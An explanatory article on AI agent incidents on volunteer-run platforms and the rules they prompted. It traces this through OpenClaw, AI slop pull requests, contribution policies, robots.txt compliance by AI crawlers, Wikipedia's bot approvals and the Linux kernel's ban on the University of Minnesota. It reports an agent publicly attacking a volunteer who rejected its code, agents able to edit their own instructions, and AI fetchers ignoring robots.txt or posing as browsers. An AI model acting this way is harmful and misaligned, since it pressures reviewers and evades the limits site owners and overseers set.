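# Viral AI agent incidents and the rules that platforms made in response

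## Agents, volunteer platforms and the kinds of rule they make

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps, such as editing an encyclopedia article or submitting code to a software project. During 2026 several agents caused public trouble on volunteer-run sites. In February, one published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a Python plotting library. In the same months, many such sites wrote rules restricting or banning agents. Whether an incident led to a particular rule needs checking case by case, because some communities had banned AI-written text or code years earlier and the volume of poor machine-made contributions was rising anyway.

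### Agents, bots and operators

A bot is any automated account. Bots are much older than language models, and until recently nearly all of them ran fixed scripts. A programmer writes a script for one task, such as replacing dead links with archived copies, and the program repeats it until someone stops it. Such a script can do a lot of damage, but a careful reader of the code could usually have predicted what kind.

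An agent's operator sets a goal in ordinary language, and the model chooses a step, takes it, looks at the result and chooses the next. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this sense, for a system that plans and acts over many rounds in pursuit of a goal. The difference between an agent and a fixed script matters most when something goes wrong. A link-fixing script that reaches a locked page fails or moves on to the next one, while an agent's response to a refusal depends on the model, its instructions and whatever it has read along the way.

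The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent or bot running and can stop it. Shapira and colleagues use "owner" for someone who configures the agent, controls the machine it runs on and can change or withdraw its permissions. The company that supplies the model also shapes the agent's behaviour through training. Strangers who write to the agent can influence it too, though they have no authority over it. A volunteer who receives the agent's work can see little more than an account name and the work itself.

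Many of the agents in the 2026 incidents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that first appeared in November 2025 and came into wide use early the next year. It connects a language model of the operator's choice to messaging apps, tools, stored memory and a scheduler. An agent's character is set out in plain text files. *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes separate files for operating instructions, for persona and tone, and for long-term memory, plus a log for each day. The software loads the instructions and persona at the start of every session, so the agent keeps the same character, and the memory files let it resume earlier work. Login details are stored in a separate folder. With credentials for a mailbox or a code-hosting account, the agent can act there under its own name.

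The operator can edit all the text files, and Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent can too, including its own operating instructions. An operator who wrote two harmless lines in January may therefore be running a rather different agent by March without having edited the files since.

A timer keeps an OpenClaw agent going for days. At each interval, the software prompts the model to read a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. In spring 2026, OpenClaw's documentation gave a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins. The timer runs day and night unless the operator restricts its hours or switches it off. By November, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the timer had become an ordinary scheduled job, which still runs every 30 minutes by default and which the operator can edit, disable or delete.

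It is less clear how much independence this produces in practice. Shapira and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents continuously for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. People initiated most of what the agents did. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, setting up email accounts required a lot of human help, and even an agent instructed to act on its own kept returning for directions. Software bugs may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after upgrading the software. The study tested early-2026 models in one laboratory, so it does not establish what any particular agent did elsewhere. It does mean that an agent acting by itself is a hypothesis, and that prompting by a person is usually a plausible alternative explanation.

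### How a contribution gets in

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software and propose changes to the official version, but few people can change that version themselves. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes how this usually works on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Outside contributors typically have no write access, so they work on a copy and send in a pull request, which is a proposal to bring their change into the project. A maintainer, often a volunteer, decides what enters the project. The maintainer reads the proposal, checks that it works and fits the design, perhaps asks for revisions, and then merges or closes it. Contributors have a better chance if the maintainers know them and they answer questions during the review.

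On most Wikipedia articles, an edit goes live as soon as the editor saves it, before anyone else checks it. Volunteers then watch a running list of recent changes, and anyone can undo a bad edit in a few clicks because every article keeps its full history. Both Wikipedia and software projects eventually need a person to read contributions, but a bad pull request may take up a maintainer's evening without any user noticing, while a bad edit to Wikipedia misleads readers until somebody catches it.

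That was workable as long as writing was slow. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, write that the old system assumes that a human author understands the change and that contributors put in effort of their own in return for reviewers' scarce attention. The effort of writing a bug fix kept out most people who did not care whether it was any good. Language models have removed most of that effort, but reviewing a fix takes as long as before, or longer when the text looks plausible and the sender cannot explain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), summing up earlier research, describes this as a transfer in which contributors gain and the work of checking falls on reviewers and maintainers.

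In March 2026, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, gave estimates of the workload for Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. He said a popular project used to receive two or three security reports a week, and some were now getting hundreds at once. He also estimated two to eight unbudgeted hours of a maintainer's time. If each report takes that long, one hundred would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty full working weeks, for people who mostly have other jobs.

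Such material is usually called AI slop, meaning low-quality AI output that is sent in volume and takes more work to review than to make. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar word in the title or a label. They found 1,786 after removing false hits. Contributors opened 62 of these in January 2026 and 335 in July.

I would not be true to those numbers to treat them as a measure of the flood itself.

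The count includes only cases that maintainers labelled, so it would also rise if labelling became more common. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any labelled cases, and two of those projects accounted for over 40 percent of the total.

Some of what agents send is useful. Axios also reported that the security company Aisle had used its agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A project that refuses all machine-made work turns away findings like these along with the slop.

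### The kinds of rule

Many open-source projects now have an AI contribution policy, a written statement of whether and how contributors may use AI. Hora and colleagues collected 281 of them, most of which permit AI-written code on conditions. Across software projects and other volunteer platforms, the rules come in five main kinds:

- Under a blanket ban, a community refuses a whole class of contributor or content, whatever the quality of the single case. The policy of the programming language Zig reads "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose" (an LLM is a large language model).
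- Under a ban on autonomous agents only, people may use AI as a tool but must stay in charge of the work. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, an aid for programmers in the Rust language, allow AI assistance and forbid agents to open pull requests.
- Under an approval system, a bot or agent may act only after someone has reviewed its operator and its task. English-language Wikipedia has long required this of bots.
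- Under a disclosure rule, contributors may use AI if they declare it. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, attaches no penalty to AI tools, but its maintainers reject pull requests that they suspect of hiding them.
- Some projects close the door to all outsiders. PocketBase, a database project, responded to "recent LLM spam" by letting only existing collaborators open pull requests.

Projects often combine these kinds of rule, which are not always distinct. The team behind Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, wants contributors to get its agreement before they submit any significant change, but it is approving the work rather than whoever submits it.

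The rules differ in what someone must find out to enforce them. For a blanket ban, maintainers must tell machine-written work from human work. A ban on autonomous agents is even harder to enforce, because the same code might come from an unattended program or from a person who pressed the button. A disclosure rule depends on contributors being honest. An approval system takes volunteers' time at the start but gives them a responsible person to contact. Closing a project to outside contributions requires no detection, but it also shuts out the human newcomers from whom future maintainers come. Hora and colleagues consider it an open question whether projects can sustain this in the long run.

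### Focusing events, and three tests for each case

Political scientists have long argued over how far disasters change policy. In 1984 John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis, symbol or personal experience that gives a problem the push it needs to get officials' attention. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in *After Disaster*, a study of the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that, under Birkland's definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, must harm a particular place or community or reveal possible harm to it, and must become known to policy makers and the public at practically the same time. Their example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

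An agent's public attack on a named volunteer fits this description rather well. A rising number of bad pull requests is instead closer to what Kingdon called an indicator, a measure that worsens gradually until people can no longer ignore it.

The rival explanation is that the pressure was already building and the event only supplied the story. Birkland has moved some way towards this view. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper, calls the earlier theory too mechanical and argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. Political support for the US nuclear power industry had collapsed by 1974, although many people blame the industry's decline on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Likewise, conservatives had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act for years before the attacks of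 September 2001.

DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events seldom made change possible but accumulated experience did, and in which the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions could also matter. A project might therefore change its rules because of an incident at another project, a possibility that seems especially relevant to software projects that watch one another closely.

Three tests help to separate these explanations: whether the rule came after the incident, whether its authors cite the incident, and whether a draft existed beforehand. An incident cannot have caused an older rule, but a later date proves little in a year when so many projects were writing their first AI rules. The policy of Starship, a tool for customising the command line, forbids contributions through OpenClaw by name. The software took that name only on 30 January 2026, so the wording cannot be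 older than that, but naming the software does not show that an incident prompted the rule. A discussion in which the rule's authors point to the incident is much better evidence. A draft from before the incident counts against the incident as the cause, even if everyone talked about it on the day of the vote.

When one community copies another's rule, the text leaves traces such as links and identical sentences. Copied behaviour is harder to identify, because two agents that respond to rejection in the same way may run on the same model with similar instructions, without either having read about the other.

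The adoption of a rule is not evidence that it worked. DeLeo and colleagues make a similar point about laws that legislatures pass after disasters. Even if labelled slop falls, the operators may have stopped, sent their agents to another project (displacement), or carried on and hidden the AI (concealment). A project's own count of bad pull requests can't distinguish between these three cases.

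## 1993 to 2020: rules for bots on Usenet, the web and Wikipedia

Volunteers were writing rules for automated programs more than thirty years before OpenClaw appeared. Those rules have track records, which rules from 2026 do not have yet. On Usenet and the early web, the rules were customs that programmers could ignore, while Wikipedia required bot operators to apply for permission.

### Usenet, 1993: a program that cancelled messages

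Usenet is a network of discussion groups, called newsgroups, that dates from around 1980. A new message passes from server to server until nearly all of them hold a copy. Nobody owns the network, so nobody can directly delete a message from every server. Instead, an author can send a second message, called a cancel, that instructs each server to delete its copy. In the early 1990s, servers hardly checked who had sent a cancel, so anyone could remove another person's posts with a simple forgery.

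Services that let people post anonymously on Usenet had become popular, but many administrators disliked them. Richard Depew of Munroe Falls, Ohio, wrote a program to cancel posts from these services automatically and called it ARMM, for Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation. According to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of programmers' slang, the program malfunctioned on the night of 30 March 1993 because its test for anonymous posts also matched the control messages it sent out. It responded to its first message with a second, to the second with a third, and so on. Each new message copied the headers of the last and added some text, until the headers alone took up several screens. More than 200 of these messages landed in news.admin.policy, a newsgroup for administrators. They crashed at least one mail system and annoyed people who paid line charges for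 their Usenet feed, though other readers found the incident very funny.

ARMM became a standard cautionary tale, but an advertisement posted a year later had more influence on the written customs on cancelling. In April 1994 two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in several thousand newsgroups at once. They didn't apologise and, according to Techdirt (2020), claimed to have made over $100,000 from the advertisement and set up a company to do the same for other people. Administrators now wanted somebody to run cancelling programs, and the argument shifted to which posts those programs should be allowed to remove.

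The customs that emerged over the next few years allowed a third party to cancel a message for its volume but never for its content. The Breidbart Index measured volume by taking the square root of the number of newsgroups each copy of a message went to, then adding up the results. An advertisement that someone posts separately to 20 groups scores 20. A single copy that appears in 20 groups at once, which readers' software can show them just once, scores about 4.5. A message could be cancelled if it reached a score of 20 within 45 days. People who ran cancelling programs were also supposed to announce what they had removed and to mark their cancels, so that an administrator who disagreed could set a server to ignore them.

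These customs addressed ARMM's faults rather well, because anyone could calculate a Breidbart score, whereas Depew alone had decided which posts to cancel. By the tests for causation, though, spam is the more likely cause of the customs, because the threshold measures spam and would not have helped against anonymous posts. The customs also didn't restrain people who didn't accept them. Vandals kept forging cancels, and eventually many administrators set their servers to ignore all cancels.

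### The web, 1994: a file that asks crawlers to stay out

A crawler is a program that fetches a web page, follows the links on it and fetches those pages too. In the early 1990s people mostly called such programs robots. Martijn Koster, who ran a web server at the British software company Nexor, first tried appealing to the people who wrote them. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked, "Are you sure you really need a robot?" He pointed out that plenty already existed and that a new one would strain networks all over the world.

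The documents from 1994 suggest that robots.txt was a response to several incidents, although the usual account blames a single crawler that overwhelmed Koster's site. The novelist Charles Stross, then a programmer, has claimed to have written that crawler. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) refers instead to multiple crawlers overwhelming the site. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), which Koster wrote up for a mailing list of robot authors, refers to problems on several occasions in 1993 and 1994. Some robots had swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others had followed links that triggered actions, such as casting a vote.

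Koster circulated the idea on 25 February 1994 in *Important* (1994), a message to the web developers' mailing list. Koster offered "a partial solution", reported that the major robot writers were in favour, and asked people not to restart the debate over whether robots were good or bad. By 3 July, a little over four months later, most robots in operation either followed the standard or had promised to, according to Koster's *ANNOUNCE* (1994). Few rules in this history have a clearer link to their incidents, since the standard's introduction gives them as the reason for it.

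The mechanism is a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of a website. A line beginning "User-agent" names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to mean all crawlers, and the "Disallow" lines below it list the parts of the site that the crawler should not visit. A single slash after "Disallow" covers the whole site, so a site owner can ask all crawlers to stay away with two lines. A compliant crawler requests the file first, finds the group of lines with its own name, or the asterisk group if there is none, and skips whatever those lines disallow.

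Nothing on the server forces a crawler to obey robots.txt. The server will normally send the forbidden pages to anyone who requests them, and crawlers name themselves, so a crawler can give a false name or pass for an ordinary browser. According to the 1994 text, the standard "is not enforced by anybody". It remained an informal agreement for 28 years, and Google complained that developers interpreted it in somewhat different ways. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, adopted a formal version. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues) settles many of the open questions. If two rules conflict, the more specific one applies. A crawler shouldn't rely on a copy of the file for more than 24 hours. If the file does not exist, the crawler may visit any page, but if the server is failing, it must assume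 that everything is off limits.

The formal version did not make the rules more binding. A draft that the IETF (2022) circulated in June said crawlers "are expected to obey" them, while the final text says crawlers "are requested to honor" them. Both versions warn that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, and Koster and colleagues add that listing forbidden paths reveals them to everyone. Courts may not enforce the rules either. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a law paper, concludes that following the file is voluntary and that ignoring it is not clearly illegal.

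In the early years, people enforced the rules by publicly embarrassing developers. Koster kept a public list of active robots, and developers read the same mailing lists as the people whose servers their robots visited. In October 1994 one developer, Nick Arnett, warned list members that his company's crawler would hit their servers fairly hard. Roy Fielding, one of the web's leading engineers, replied, "This is just plain irresponsible," and Connolly (1994) passed the rebuke on to the whole list under the subject line *No Nasty Robots!*

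Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, wrote of "considerable public pressure" to comply and thought that robots had recently upset fewer site owners. That was the impression of the standard's inventor, without a count behind it, and in the week of writing a robot crashed Koster's own server with 170 requests in a row. (People sometimes tell this crash as the origin of robots.txt. It came nearly a year after the standard.)

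### How far AI crawlers obey robots.txt

Site owners turned to the file again when companies began collecting web pages to train language models. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a stronger successor to the file, almost no sites restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5 percent of the text in common training collections and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites.

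Whether a crawler obeys robots.txt depends a good deal on what kind it is. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk for a company's next model, while fetchers retrieve a particular page when someone asks a chatbot a question. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested both kinds on two small websites, one that barred all crawlers and one that barred AI crawlers by name. Over the six months to March 2025, the large companies' training crawlers obeyed, except Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The researchers also asked chatbots to visit the sites, partly through third-party apps in ChatGPT's store. Of the 23 crawlers behind those apps, 20 never fetched robots.txt.

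A larger experiment found lower compliance. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, logged 130 self-declared bots on 36 of their university's websites over 40 days. On one busy site they also ran four versions of robots.txt in turn, for two weeks each: the site's normal file, one asking crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, one asking most of them to keep to a single section, and one asking most of them to stay out completely. For each bot they calculated the share of its behaviour that complied, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.618 for the delay, 0.314 for the single section and 0.261 for the full ban.

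These are the scores of some well-known AI crawlers:

| Crawler | Company has promised to obey | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | yes | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | yes | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetcher) | yes | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| Applebot (Apple, search) | yes | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
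| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | no | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | no | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules in robots.txt get stricter. The trend is probably real, but the averages exaggerate it. Many bots already left 30 seconds between visits before the researchers requested a delay, so much of the measured compliance with that rule was coincidental. Under the full ban, the score is the share of a bot's requests that went to robots.txt itself, and the researchers left out bots with fewer than five visits under any version of the file. A crawler that obeyed the ban by reading it once and staying away for a fortnight would therefore not count. Some of the least compliant bots may also have been scrapers using a reputable crawler's name. However, 15 of the 47 bots in the full-ban test never checked robots.txt,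 so its wording could not have affected them.

In early 2025, OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, requested only robots.txt under the full ban. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models about pages on websites that the researchers controlled (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour in 99.9 percent of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested the file, and neither, as far as the researchers could tell, did xAI's. OpenAI's documentation now states that because a person initiates each visit, "robots.txt rules may not apply". The test sites allowed all crawlers, so no fetcher broke a rule, but a fetcher that does not read the file cannot be following it. The two studies used different sites and methods, but most likely OpenAI's fetcher used to comply and the company later decided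 that it didn't need to.

In 1995 Koster worried most about robots that ordinary users could run themselves, because of "the sheer number of possible users" and because only one person gained from each visit. He talked to the programmers, and some of them cancelled their releases. Thirty years later, that kind of robot is built into products with hundreds of millions of users, and appealing to programmers on a mailing list is unlikely to have the same effect.

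Other figures come from TollBit, which sells websites a paywall for bots and so benefits from reports that bots ignore robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier level. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure was 30 percent for the last quarter of that year. PPC Land gave a figure of about 15 percent for the first half of 2026, but it covers only page fetchers in Europe, so it is not evidence of a decline. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, including visits that the crawler's owner considers exempt. Much of the rise may therefore come from fetchers that companies no longer consider bound by robots.txt.

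Even when crawlers obey a site owner's rules, chatbots can still get the site's content indirectly. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed slightly different facts to each visiting crawler, such as a different home town for the same invented person. They then asked chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot gave the home town shown only to Google's crawler, the information must have come through Google. Ten of the 18 chatbots returned facts shown to a search engine's crawler, and six returned facts shown only to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers.

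After two months the researchers took half the sites offline and fully banned crawlers from the rest. Twelve of the chatbots kept returning the content in both cases, and only Duck.ai stopped in both. The crawlers had collected the content before the ban, so this doesn't show that any of them disobeyed it. But it means that a site owner who wants to keep content out of chatbots may have to keep it out of search engines as well.

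Many of the people with the most to protect have never used robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* also surveyed 203 artists and found that 59 percent had not heard of it. More than three quarters of the 1,182 artists' websites in the study were hosted by eight companies, and only one of those let customers edit the file directly, on its paid plan. Squarespace offered a simple switch against AI crawlers, which 17 percent of the artists there had turned on.

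### Wikipedia, 2002: Rambot and permission in advance

In October 2002, when Wikipedia was less than two years old, an editor named Derek Ramsey used a program called Rambot to create roughly 30,000 articles on American towns and counties from United States census data. Each article used the same template, filled in with local figures for population, area and income. The English-language edition grew by more than half within days.

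Unlike ARMM, this bot had not malfunctioned. Its figures were mostly right, and some editors were delighted to have them. Others complained that the new articles had buried human edits in the list of recent changes and that the random article button now kept leading to small towns in the Midwest. The underlying disagreement was over whether a table of census data written out as sentences is an encyclopaedia article. The community addressed the practical complaints by requiring anyone who wanted to run a bot to show beforehand that it was harmless and useful and would not overload the servers. Bots would also get a flag to keep their edits out of the ordinary list of changes. In 2006 the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers with programming experience, took over judging requests.

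Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, sets out the procedure in detail. An approval runs like this:

1. The operator, an editor in good standing who knows the kind of work in question, opens a separate account for the bot. Its name normally ends in "Bot", and its user page names the operator.
2. The operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person checks its edits. The request links to a discussion in which other editors agreed that they wanted the task done.
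3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group allows a short trial. The operator watches the bot, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes, while anyone may comment or ask questions.
4. If the trial goes well and nobody has raised a serious objection, the group approves the task. A bureaucrat, meaning a volunteer with power over account rights, then adds the bot flag. This lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.
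5. The bot runs, by custom at no more than twenty edits a minute unless the group has agreed to more. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
6. If something goes wrong, editors can often press a stop button on the bot's page. Any administrator may block a bot that has no approval or strays from its task. The operator has to repair the damage, and the community can later withdraw the approval.

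Depew's program would very likely have failed at the third step, because its bug showed as soon as it issued its first cancels. A speed limit would hardly have helped with Rambot, because at twenty edits a minute it could still have made its 30,000 articles in 25 hours. Having to get agreement first would have delayed it, and the present policy requires approval for any large-scale creation of articles, which editors take to mean more than about 25 or 50.

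The policy also forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context. This includes correcting spelling, because an apparent mistake may be deliberate, as in a quotation, and no list of rules covers every such case. The policy allows exceptions for tasks such as removing vandalism, if the community has accepted a certain rate of error. Most edits made by an agent running on a language model depend on context, and Wikipedia later wrote separate rules for language models.

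Another clause covers people who edit like machines. Anyone who makes fast, careless edits in bulk has to stop, and it is "irrelevant" for the purposes of a dispute whether the edits come from a bot, a person with a script or an unaided person. Administrators can therefore act on the damage without first proving what caused it, which is usually not possible under bans on AI-written code.

### BetacommandBot: approval of a task and trust in an operator

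The worst quarrel over an approved bot was about BetacommandBot, which did necessary work enforcing Wikipedia's rules on copyrighted images. In 2007 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, gave its projects a year to bring their use of these images under control. On the English edition, each image needs a written justification for every article that uses it. BetacommandBot, run by an editor with the username Betacommand, checked image pages for this justification. Tens of thousands of times, it marked an image without one for deletion and notified the uploader.

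Uploaders received stacks of notices that many of them couldn't understand. Some had written a justification but left out the article's name or used a form that the bot didn't recognise. The bot's defenders had a point when they said it was enforcing Wikipedia's own policy, but a person looking at the same page could often have fixed the problem in less time than it took to argue about the deletion. Editors also found the operator curt and unwilling to change course. Administrators repeatedly blocked the bot, and others unblocked it.

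The Bot Approvals Group could do little about the last complaint. Under the policy, it rules on tasks and has "no authority on operator behavior", so other bodies took up the conflict. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that settles Wikipedia's most stubborn disputes, had already removed Betacommand's administrator rights in 2007, after an earlier argument that also involved automated editing. It heard a second case in 2008. At the end of that year, the community restricted the operator personally to an average of no more than four edits a minute and required a public proposal before any series of edits to more than 25 pages. After further disputes over those limits, the committee banned Betacommand in 2012 for at least a year.

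The system eventually restrained an approved operator, but it took about five years and a great deal of volunteers' time. Before approval, reviewers considered whether the task was wanted and whether the code worked, but they could not have known how the operator would respond to a large number of complaints. Other people could not easily take over the bot and run it more gently, because the policy encourages operators to publish their code but does not require it.

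### What approved bots did for Wikipedia

ClueBot NG, which has run since late 2010, scores new edits with a program trained on examples of vandalism and undoes the worst within seconds. In the first half of 2011 it broke down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used these outages to compare how quickly Wikipedia removed bad edits with and without the bot. Bad edits stayed up almost twice as long while it was down, though people and other tools did eventually remove them.

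The outages were not a randomized experiment, but vandals had no obvious reason to behave differently in those weeks. The finding is therefore a fairly good measure of what Wikipedia would lose if it refused all bots. However, it covers only one bot, with a narrow task and a known rate of false alarms, and does not measure the effect of bots that write articles.

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), which attracted a lot of press, Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues argued that Wikipedia's bots get in one another's way. They studied edits from 2001 to 2010 in 13 language editions and counted how often one bot reverted another, meaning it undid the other's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On the English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, while humans reverted other humans an average of 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each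 other's work for years. The researchers described these exchanges as sterile fights that no one had designed or supervised.

Geiger and Halfaker replied later the same year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the count, then read the bots' edit summaries and looked up what the bots had been doing. Most of the supposed fighting was routine maintenance. For example, when an editor renames an article, a bot corrects any old title that redirects to it. If the editor changes the name back, another bot corrects the redirect again. This restores the redirect page to its earlier version, so it counts as one bot reverting another, even though both did what editors wanted. Links between language editions produced many more such cases, because until 2013 bots had to update them separately in every article whenever a page moved.

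The reply is convincing. Bots make far more edits than people do, so a higher number of reverts per bot is weak evidence of conflict, and only the second study checked what the edits were for. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation at the time, which calls for some caution, but the pair published their data and code. They did find real conflicts in a small minority of cases, where operators had given bots incompatible instructions. It is harder to say whether the approval system kept these conflicts rare, because there is no large Wikipedia without one to compare.

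### What the two approaches relied on

Within months, most of the web's crawlers were following robots.txt, at almost no cost and with no official to enforce it. This worked because the people who wrote crawlers in 1994 were few, knew of one another by name and cared what the others thought of them. Later search companies had a milder version of the same motive, since a site could block them and vanish from their results. An AI company answering a customer's question has less reason to comply. To block a visitor, a site must first recognise it, but Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent its requests through more than a thousand networks.

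A Wikipedia bot needs an account to make lasting changes, and an administrator can quickly block that account. This makes the approval system enforceable, but day to day the system depends mostly on operators who want to stay on the site. Ramsey and Betacommand were both established editors with reputations to lose, and the people behind ClueBot NG went through the approval process. Someone who doesn't care about staying can skip approval, open an ordinary account and let a program edit at a human pace. The rules allow any administrator to stop plainly bad edits, but a volunteer has to notice plausible errors before anyone can stop them.

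## 2021 to 2023: the Linux kernel bans a university and Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT

Anyone may propose a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by emailing it to the developers in charge of that part of the code. Reviewers of these proposed changes, called patches, generally assume that the sender means well. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested this assumption by submitting patches under invented names that looked useful but contained deliberate flaws. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change recorded in a project's history).

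### The Linux kernel and the University of Minnesota

In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department counted four test patches, one of which was actually valid. Reviewers stopped all four before they reached the kernel. (Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes the Linux news site LWN, gives the number as five, from two false accounts.)

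The experiment became widely known in November 2020, when Lu posted a summary of the resulting paper on Twitter. Other researchers objected that the reviewers had never consented to take part, and several complained to the security conference that had accepted the paper. In December, Wu and Lu (2020) apologised for a misleading summary and explained their methods in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, but they didn't withdraw the paper.

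On 6 April 2021 the kernel's developers received five more patches from the university, this time from a different project that used a program to find bugs in the code automatically. The patches were of poor quality but submitted in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, thought they were another round of the experiment and complained on 20 April. The next day he wrote, "I will now have to ban all future contributions from your University." The ban applied to anyone with a university email address, according to PC Gamer's *Research scandal sees Linux Kernel ban 'all future contributions'*.

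Kroah-Hartman also began reverting the university's earlier commits. The day after the ban, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, announced that the vast majority of them seemed to be in good faith, as Corbet (2021) reported in *A statement on the UMN mess*. The board still had every one of them checked. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results for all 435:

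| Result of the review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Faulty, still needed fixing | 39 |
| Faulty, but already fixed | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

About 80 percent of the commits were sound and about 15 percent had been faulty. Without a similar check on other contributors, it is hard to say whether 15 percent is unusually high. The reviewers found honest mistakes, and none of the deliberately flawed patches had got in.

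Banning only the contributors who sent the test patches would have achieved very little, because they were invented and had nothing to lose. The university had a reputation and research grants to protect, an ethics board, and power over its staff that the kernel's developers lacked. The timing suggests that this leverage mattered. Complaints to the researchers and the conference in late 2020 had led only to a clarification. The department issued a statement on the day of the ban, and the researchers apologised three days later, according to the University of Minnesota's *Linux incident*. By 29 April they had also withdrawn the paper, as Corbet (2021) noted in *An update on the UMN affair*.

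By then the Linux Foundation and the general press were also putting pressure on them, as the Foundation had formally asked for the withdrawal and the press had picked up the story. But the press was interested largely because of the ban. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that "UMN banned" is news, while "John Smith banned" is not.

The ban may not have changed the university's view of the ethics. Another commenter there, the kernel developer Ted Ts'o, wrote that the university still denied having done research on human subjects. The same issue arose in 2025, when researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit.

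Because the ban applied to an email domain, it mainly stopped people who were open about where they worked, and most of them had taken no part in the experiment. A student in another department who found a bug in Linux could no longer send in a fix from a university address. The ban could not stop anyone from repeating the experiment, since the researchers had used false names from the start. A visiting student in the same group had also sent four honest patches from a Gmail account, and the advisory board overlooked these patches until the university mentioned them.

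The emergency review also made work for the kernel's developers. The board thanked 85 of them, and much of their work went into confirming that correct code was correct. They were also turning away a useful source of fixes. In *Re* (2021), a message accepting the university's apology on behalf of the board, Cook pointed out that many researchers study Linux but few send patches.

Some kernel developers thought their side should apologise too. On 29 April, a week after the board had said otherwise, Kroah-Hartman was still describing commits from the university's addresses as sent in "bad faith". Pavel Machek, another kernel developer, asked on the mailing list, "Do we owe them apology, too?" Cook conceded that the wording was "sub-optimal" and left the question of an apology to Kroah-Hartman.

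The ban eased only partly. Kroah-Hartman dropped the reverts of commits that reviewers had found valid. The board suggested that an experienced developer check the university's new patches before submission. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, described this as normal practice at many companies. Cook wrote of mentoring and a fresh start. But on 29 January 2022, nine months after the ban, Kroah-Hartman responded to new patches from Lu's group by telling Lu that maintainers should still accept nothing from the university "until further public notice" (*Re*, 2022, signed "Greg KH").

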